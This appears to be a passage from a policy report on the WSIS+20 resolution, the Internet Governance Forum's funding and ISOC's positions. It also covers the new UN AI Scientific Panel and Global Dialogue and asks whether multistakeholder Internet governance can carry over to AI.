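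IGF community members discussed the paragraph the day after its adoption, and the Internet Governance Forum's *MAG Working Group on IGF Strengthening and Strategy* (2025) records their disagreement. Some feared that a formal track for governments would change the nature of the forum or split it into silos. Others thought a mechanism for governments could be useful if it stayed open and well integrated. Participants also recognised that some governments, particularly in developing countries, wanted clearer ways to take part and more reason to do so.

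ISOC shared the fear of a split, and in April 2026 Gahnberg warned in *From Commitments to Practice* that the dialogue must not develop into a "two-tier system". But the IGF already holds ministerial meetings on the day before its main programme and has a track for members of parliament, so a session aimed at governments is not new. The risk depends on whether the session reduces other participants' access or influence.

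The people who run the forum have so far interpreted the resolution cautiously. An expert meeting in New York proposed adapting the existing ministerial sessions instead of adding a new track, with governments advising on what they needed (Internet Governance Forum, 2026). The forum's programme advisers met in Nairobi in June, and the Internet Governance Forum's *First Open Consultations and MAG Meeting* (2026) reports strong support for a dialogue "fully embedded" in the multistakeholder model. The next IGF, the first since the resolution, will take place in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026 (Media Rights Agenda, *Internet Governance Forum Secretariat Issues Call for Session Proposals for 2026 IGF*).

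This protects the forum's openness but does little about the governance deficit. The G77 members were concerned about decisions that rich countries and large companies make elsewhere, and the IGF cannot make or overturn them. Even a separate governmental segment would have given developing countries a place to talk but no new power over technology companies. If the dialogue is just an improved version of the old ministerial sessions, governments that hoped for more may conclude, as some did about enhanced cooperation, that they have received a vague promise.

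Supporters of multistakeholder and multilateral governance could both claim that the resolution backed their approach. In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, a post on ISOC's website that may not reflect its official position and does not mention AI, Rosas (2025) called the resolution "a significant victory". In *WSIS+20 Review Concludes as UN General Assembly Adopts Final Resolution by Consensus* (2025), the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), an intergovernmental body of post-Soviet states, listed "consolidating a multilateral approach to Internet governance" among the things the resolution advocates.

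The RCC's summary is wrong if taken literally. The chapter on Internet governance calls it "multi-stakeholder in nature" and never uses the word "multilateral". The RCC works largely in Russian, so a mistranslation is possible. But the rest of the resolution partly supports its reading. States reaffirmed the whole Tunis Agenda, which describes public policy on the Internet as a sovereign right of states. They also kept enhanced cooperation and, from Rev. 1 onwards, added the sovereign equality of states to the introduction. ISOC has the better case on the wording about the Internet, but the RCC can cite older commitments that ISOC also asked states to reaffirm.

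### ISOC's plan for carrying out the resolution

ISOC consulted its community in early 2026 and published its *WSIS+20 Implementation Non-Paper* (2026) on 3 July. A non-paper is an informal text that diplomats use to float ideas. ISOC promoted the document the following week at the WSIS Forum, an annual UN meeting in Geneva (Internet Society, 2026). The paper's three parts cover roadmaps, the IGF and financing, and none discusses AI governance.

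The part on roadmaps responds to the resolution's request that UN agencies write a plan for each action line and report on the work in 2027. ISOC argues that a useful plan starts from a baseline, identifies who must do what and measures results. Counting training workshops, for example, does not show whether anyone learned a skill. ISOC drafted a sample plan for Internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic directly to each other. The draft is practical work on a subject ISOC knows well, and it gives critics of the multistakeholder model a specific plan to judge.

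ISOC suggests that the IGF set its annual themes at least nine months ahead and run some programmes over several years. It also wants the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, where states review the summit's follow-up, to make IGF results a permanent agenda item. The agenda item is a sensible way to give the IGF more influence, but it relies on an intergovernmental body to follow up on a multistakeholder forum's discussions.

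During the review, G77 members asked for new financing mechanisms, which the United States opposed. As a compromise, states invited the ITU to set up a task force on financing gaps. ISOC wants the task force to consider funds that pool money from several donors, and blended finance, in which public or charitable money takes on some of the risk to attract private investors. According to figures ISOC cites, blended finance for development fell from $23.1 billion in 2023 to $18.3 billion in 2024, which makes it doubtful that private investors would fill the gap for which the G77 wanted public mechanisms.

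### Who pays for a permanent forum

The secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has depended on voluntary contributions to a UN trust fund. According to the IGF's *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026), the fund took in $2.52 million in 2025 and spent $1.90 million, mostly on staff. It had $3.25 million available at the end of the year, enough to cover about twenty months of spending at the 2025 rate if donors stopped giving.

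In the resolution, states promised the secretariat "appropriate staffing and resources" under UN budget procedures and invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding during the Assembly's 2025–2026 session. Experts at the April meeting expected the regular UN budget to cover only part of the cost, with voluntary contributions still paying for most of the staff, premises and activities. The timing was poor because the UN's 2026 budget largely follows a proposal to cut financial resources by 15% and staffing by nearly 19%, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*.

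Organisations close to the domain name system have provided some of the money. ICANN approved a one-time contribution of $1 million after the review, according to CADE's *ICANN commits US$1 million to support long-term future of Internet Governance Forum*. That is more than half of what the trust fund spent in 2025. The Internet Society told the forum that its foundation had given a total of more than $520,000 in 2025 to the trust fund, 37 national and regional forums and 25 schools of Internet governance.

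In its July paper, ISOC asked for a predictable UN contribution to the secretariat's core work, supplemented by multi-year commitments from donors. It also wants separate funding for national, regional and youth forums, where it thinks a permanent IGF can make the most difference. An advantage of the proposal is that more UN money would reduce the IGF's dependence on organisations such as ISOC. ISOC had earlier asked that existing funders help shape the Secretary-General's plan, which would have given donors an early say in the finances of a UN body.

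Participants at the April meeting also suggested seeking more funding from telecommunications operators and technology companies. That could make the forum's income steadier, but it would strengthen the objection that large companies already have too much influence over multistakeholder bodies. ISOC has proposed an annual public report on what the forum's money pays for and what remains unfunded. If the report also listed each donor's contribution, outsiders could see how much of the forum's funding came from those companies.

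## AI at the Internet Governance Forum and in the new UN bodies, 2023–2026

The IGF has had a working group on AI, the Policy Network on AI (PNAI), since 2023. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two more AI bodies, an expert panel and an annual meeting, and attached neither to the IGF. ISOC supports the IGF but has said little in public about the PNAI or the two new bodies.

### How PNAI works

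The closing messages of the IGF's 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa included a suggestion for a policy network to review the implementation of AI principles. The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) started the next year, according to its *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025). Anyone can join its mailing list and monthly online meetings. Its mandate lasts one year at a time, and it has no budget for carrying out its recommendations.

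Volunteers supply most of the content of reports by the IGF's Policy Network on AI (PNAI). In January 2025 they discussed what that year's brief should cover, and the IGF's programme advisers approved the plan in February. PNAI then collected opinions through a webinar, a session at the IGF in Norway and an anonymous online survey. The organisers sent short starting texts to the mailing list at least a week before members discussed them. In October they opened a full draft to written comments from the wider IGF community, and a consultant to the IGF secretariat edited the final version. The brief describes no test of consensus like the IETF's, so it is hard to tell how many participants support a given recommendation.

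The 2023 report covered the compatibility of different countries' AI rules, the environment, and gender and race. The 2024 report again covered compatibility and the environment, and added labour conditions and legal liability, which it treated as a way to hold AI developers to account. Both stressed the need for open multistakeholder processes.

The 2025 brief is mostly about PNAI itself. It recommends making the network a permanent, year-round AI track within the IGF, with steady resources. It also proposes mentors for newcomers and yearly figures on who contributes, so that no region or group comes to dominate. It further recommends involving more engineers and recruiting well-regarded AI researchers. PNAI evidently thought it needed more expertise, which is one of the main arguments for the multistakeholder model.

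The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (2024) was bolder when it advised a UN expert group on AI in March 2024. It proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, or making it much easier to design weapons of mass destruction. It also wanted a public list of violators and a global recall mechanism for "contaminated" large models, which would return to the market only after independent testing. A new international body, with members from governments, universities, companies and civil society, would set global standards. Levies on AI companies, scaled to their computing resources and market activity, would pay for much of it.

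The same submission suggested building on existing structures and praised a decentralised system in which "no external authority can impose coordination". It did not explain how anyone would enforce a global recall in such a system. An open group that only gives advice can include both ideas without choosing between them.

### ISOC's connection to PNAI

ISOC's most direct link to the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) was through Amrita Choudhury of its India Delhi chapter, who was one of PNAI's facilitators in 2024 and 2025. An IGF list of the working group's members also includes people from Microsoft, the OECD, the governments of Rwanda and Switzerland, and Derechos Digitales, but nobody from ISOC's central staff. Choudhury is not among the 2026 facilitators named in the IGF's *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence*. The president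 of ISOC's Nigeria chapter took part in PNAI's session at the 2025 IGF, according to Digital Watch's *Global AI Governance*.

ISOC also helps to fund the IGF, which hosts PNAI, but these ties do not make PNAI's views ISOC's own. ISOC's statements on the GDC and the WSIS+20 review contain nothing like PNAI's proposals for levies or recalls.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 states created the two UN bodies on AI that they had promised in the GDC. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, limits both to non-military AI.

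The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, giving "due consideration" to states' nominations, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year the Panel writes one summary report based on existing research. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a risk but cannot tell governments what to do about it. The resolution does not require states to approve the report, which gives the experts real control over its content.

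The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments and "all relevant stakeholders". It adopts no rules. The General Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. The second Dialogue's co-chairs must also hold intergovernmental consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, taking other stakeholders' contributions into account. These understandings will feed into the General Assembly's review of the GDC, where states may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue.

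The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) had set out its requests in January 2025 in its *IGF Policy Network on AI submission to the consultation* (2025). The resolution matches its requests for an open call, three-year terms, disclosure of conflicts of interest and an annual report. PNAI had also asked for an independent multistakeholder committee to select the Panel's members and another to advise both bodies, but states created neither.

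They also declined PNAI's request to build the Dialogue into the IGF, and instead scheduled the first one alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit and the second alongside a UN forum on science and technology. Groups beyond ISOC's usual allies also supported a link with the IGF. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition whose submission IT for Change published, wanted the Dialogue to take place within or beside existing processes, including the IGF. In *Informal consultations with stakeholders* (2025), the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 asked for a multistakeholder model in both bodies.

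### The first Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, put total attendance at 2,200, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, gives more than 4,200.

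Companies, universities and civil society groups could attend the Global Dialogue if they were accredited. People acting only in a personal capacity could not, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In the IETF, by contrast, everyone takes part as an individual. States and other participants had to sign up in advance to speak in the thematic sessions, as a United Nations transcript shows. The global programme director of the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society group, spoke in the high-level governmental segment, according to *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

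In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions welcomed the Dialogue and praised the co-chairs, but found that opportunities to engage directly with governments were limited and that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented. They asked the organisers to help participants, especially those from developing countries, get visas, to confirm clearly who was on the speakers' list, and to give at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. At a separate meeting straight after the Dialogue, participants called for more openness about how the organisers had shaped the agenda. Outside groups had made a similar complaint about the GDC consultations.

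These groups were heard in Geneva but had no vote, which made little difference because governments did not decide anything there either. Governments also disagreed about basic aims. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the G77 and China, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. Agreement seemed more likely on access to AI technology, according to the same analysis.

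The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw emerging agreement that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone" and that the world needs more international cooperation and multistakeholder engagement. This position supports wide participation but leaves open who should decide when participants disagree.

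This question will be harder to avoid at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October, the General Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to co-chair the Dialogue. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes it difficult to agree on more than the minimum that all will accept. Only governments will negotiate the common understandings, so other groups will have to exert their influence before the negotiations begin.

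The civil society coalitions want the new co-chairs to attend the IGF in Nairobi this month and use it to prepare their agenda. This would give the IGF a modest part in the UN's work on AI without changing the resolution. According to CADE's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence calls for implementation-focused UN AI governance process*, PNAI told the Dialogue in a May 2026 submission that developing countries should share in decisions and financing, not just be consulted. It also asked for independent oversight of AI systems rather than reliance mainly on companies' voluntary commitments.

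### What ISOC has said

ISOC does not appear to have taken a prominent public position on how the Panel or the Dialogue should work. Its closest known remarks come from Dan York, chief of staff in the chief executive's office, who spoke about AI at a WSIS Forum session in Geneva on 10 July 2025. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Governance & Multistakeholder Cooperation for WSIS+20* (2025).

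York said ISOC did not want "a proliferation of more events or more mechanisms", because each one adds costs that make it harder for organisations to take part. York did not mention the Panel or the Dialogue, which states were still negotiating, but the objection applies to a new annual meeting that moves between Geneva and New York. It also fits ISOC's long-standing preference for the IGF. The later requests for help with visas suggest that access was a problem, although attending the IGF in person also requires travel.

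York wanted open standards for transparency, explainability and accountability at every layer of AI technology. Engineers would explain how systems work, civil society would explain the effects on vulnerable people, governments would contribute knowledge of policy, and users would report what happens in practice. York was concerned that closed, proprietary AI systems would lock customers in and concentrate power. York also wanted to protect people from harm while preserving "innovation without permission", the freedom to put new things online without asking anyone first, but did not say how to balance the two.

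York also spoke about the 2.6 billion people who were still offline. They miss the benefits of AI tools, and their knowledge is missing from the data used to train models. This connects AI to ISOC's main work. York said that ISOC's chapters mostly focused on Internet access and that AI ethics was newer to them, though some were very involved in it. That may help explain why ISOC has said so little about the UN's AI bodies.

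### Does the model transfer to AI?

York's proposal for open standards assumes that AI companies would adopt them. Internet operators have a strong reason to adopt common protocols, because a network without them cannot exchange traffic with the others. An AI company can still sell its product without following a transparency standard, and following one may reveal something useful to its competitors.

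Speakers at an IGF session in June 2025 repeatedly questioned whether AI companies would agree to shared limits or standards, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025). Alejandro Pisanty, a veteran of Internet governance, asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would agree to limit themselves. William Drake, who has studied the field for decades, did not expect American and Chinese companies to join an AI version of the IETF and support voluntary standards. He pointed out that states once had to agree on radio frequencies to prevent interference, and that telephone networks needed common standards to connect calls between them, but it was unclear to him which parts of AI create a similar need.

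AI can also harm people who never chose to use it. Someone who appears in a sexual deepfake cannot solve the problem by switching providers. The civil society coalitions noted in their report on the first Dialogue that the environmental harms of AI often fall on communities far from those who benefit. A voluntary agreement between developers and their customers gives neither side much reason to protect these people. The Internet has this problem too. Spam and phishing harm people who had no part in designing email, and voluntary cooperation has worked less well for stopping such abuse than for connecting networks.

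Vint Cerf, who co-founded ISOC and now works for Google, was the session's best-known speaker. Luca Belli, one of its chairs, recalled that Cerf had described the Internet and AI as two different beasts at the previous IGF, in December 2024. In 2025 Cerf spoke more about what they have in common. Developers intend both to be widely accessible, and users adapt a general AI model to their own needs each time they write a prompt. But his advice on regulation differed from the usual case for the multistakeholder model. He wanted regulation to focus on the risk to users and the liability of providers. A company offering medical diagnosis or financial advice, for example, should have to show that it had taken widely accepted steps to reduce the risk.

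A multistakeholder group could help work out what those steps are. Enforcing them is a job for courts and regulators. Cerf was speaking about users, but legislators could extend liability to cover AI's harm to other people.

The Internet's model transfers better to the protocols that AI agents use to work together. An agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user, and is more useful if it can deal with other companies' agents and services. Cerf mentioned two such protocols: A2A, which lets agents communicate with each other, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects them to outside tools and information. Companies have much the same reason to adopt these protocols as network operators have to adopt Internet protocols. Cerf added that careful design could make clear which agent was responsible for an outcome, which would help settle questions of liability.

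Even here, companies may want compatibility without an open process. Roxana Radu, another speaker, observed that the largest AI companies seemed to prefer writing their own standards and sharing them through their software interfaces, rather than negotiating them with a broader community. ISOC's experience with the IETF is relevant here. York's call for open standards would be more persuasive if it focused on agents, where companies have something to gain.

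The case for including many kinds of people holds whatever companies' incentives are, because developers and officials can easily overlook what a system does to a farmer or a student, two of York's examples. Hadia Elminiawi, who spoke at the IGF session about Africa, said that countries there differ greatly in electricity, connectivity, data and skills, so one set of rules may not suit them all. These are good reasons to consult widely and to have a diverse Scientific Panel, but not to give companies a veto. Andrew Campling, who works on Internet standards, warned that companies could easily game a multistakeholder process by drawing it out until any agreement was irrelevant. Campling preferred to start from a legal duty of care and the precautionary principle.

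Drake noted that the G77 and China wanted binding commitments on AI from the UN, but doubted that states could negotiate any in the near term, partly because the Trump administration opposed multilateral regulation. The first Dialogue gave little reason to think Drake was wrong. If states cannot agree on binding rules, voluntary cooperation may be the only international option for some time.

Pisanty's account of domain names suggests how governments could make such cooperation more effective. Companies agreed to work with civil society and engineers partly because they feared that the US government would otherwise impose strong competition rules. AI companies might likewise accept limits if they expected stricter ones from a legislature. Unlike the Panel and the Dialogue, national governments and the EU can make that threat. They need not wait for new institutions, because they could follow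 Pisanty's suggestion and extend existing rules to AI, such as those for medical devices and government purchasing.
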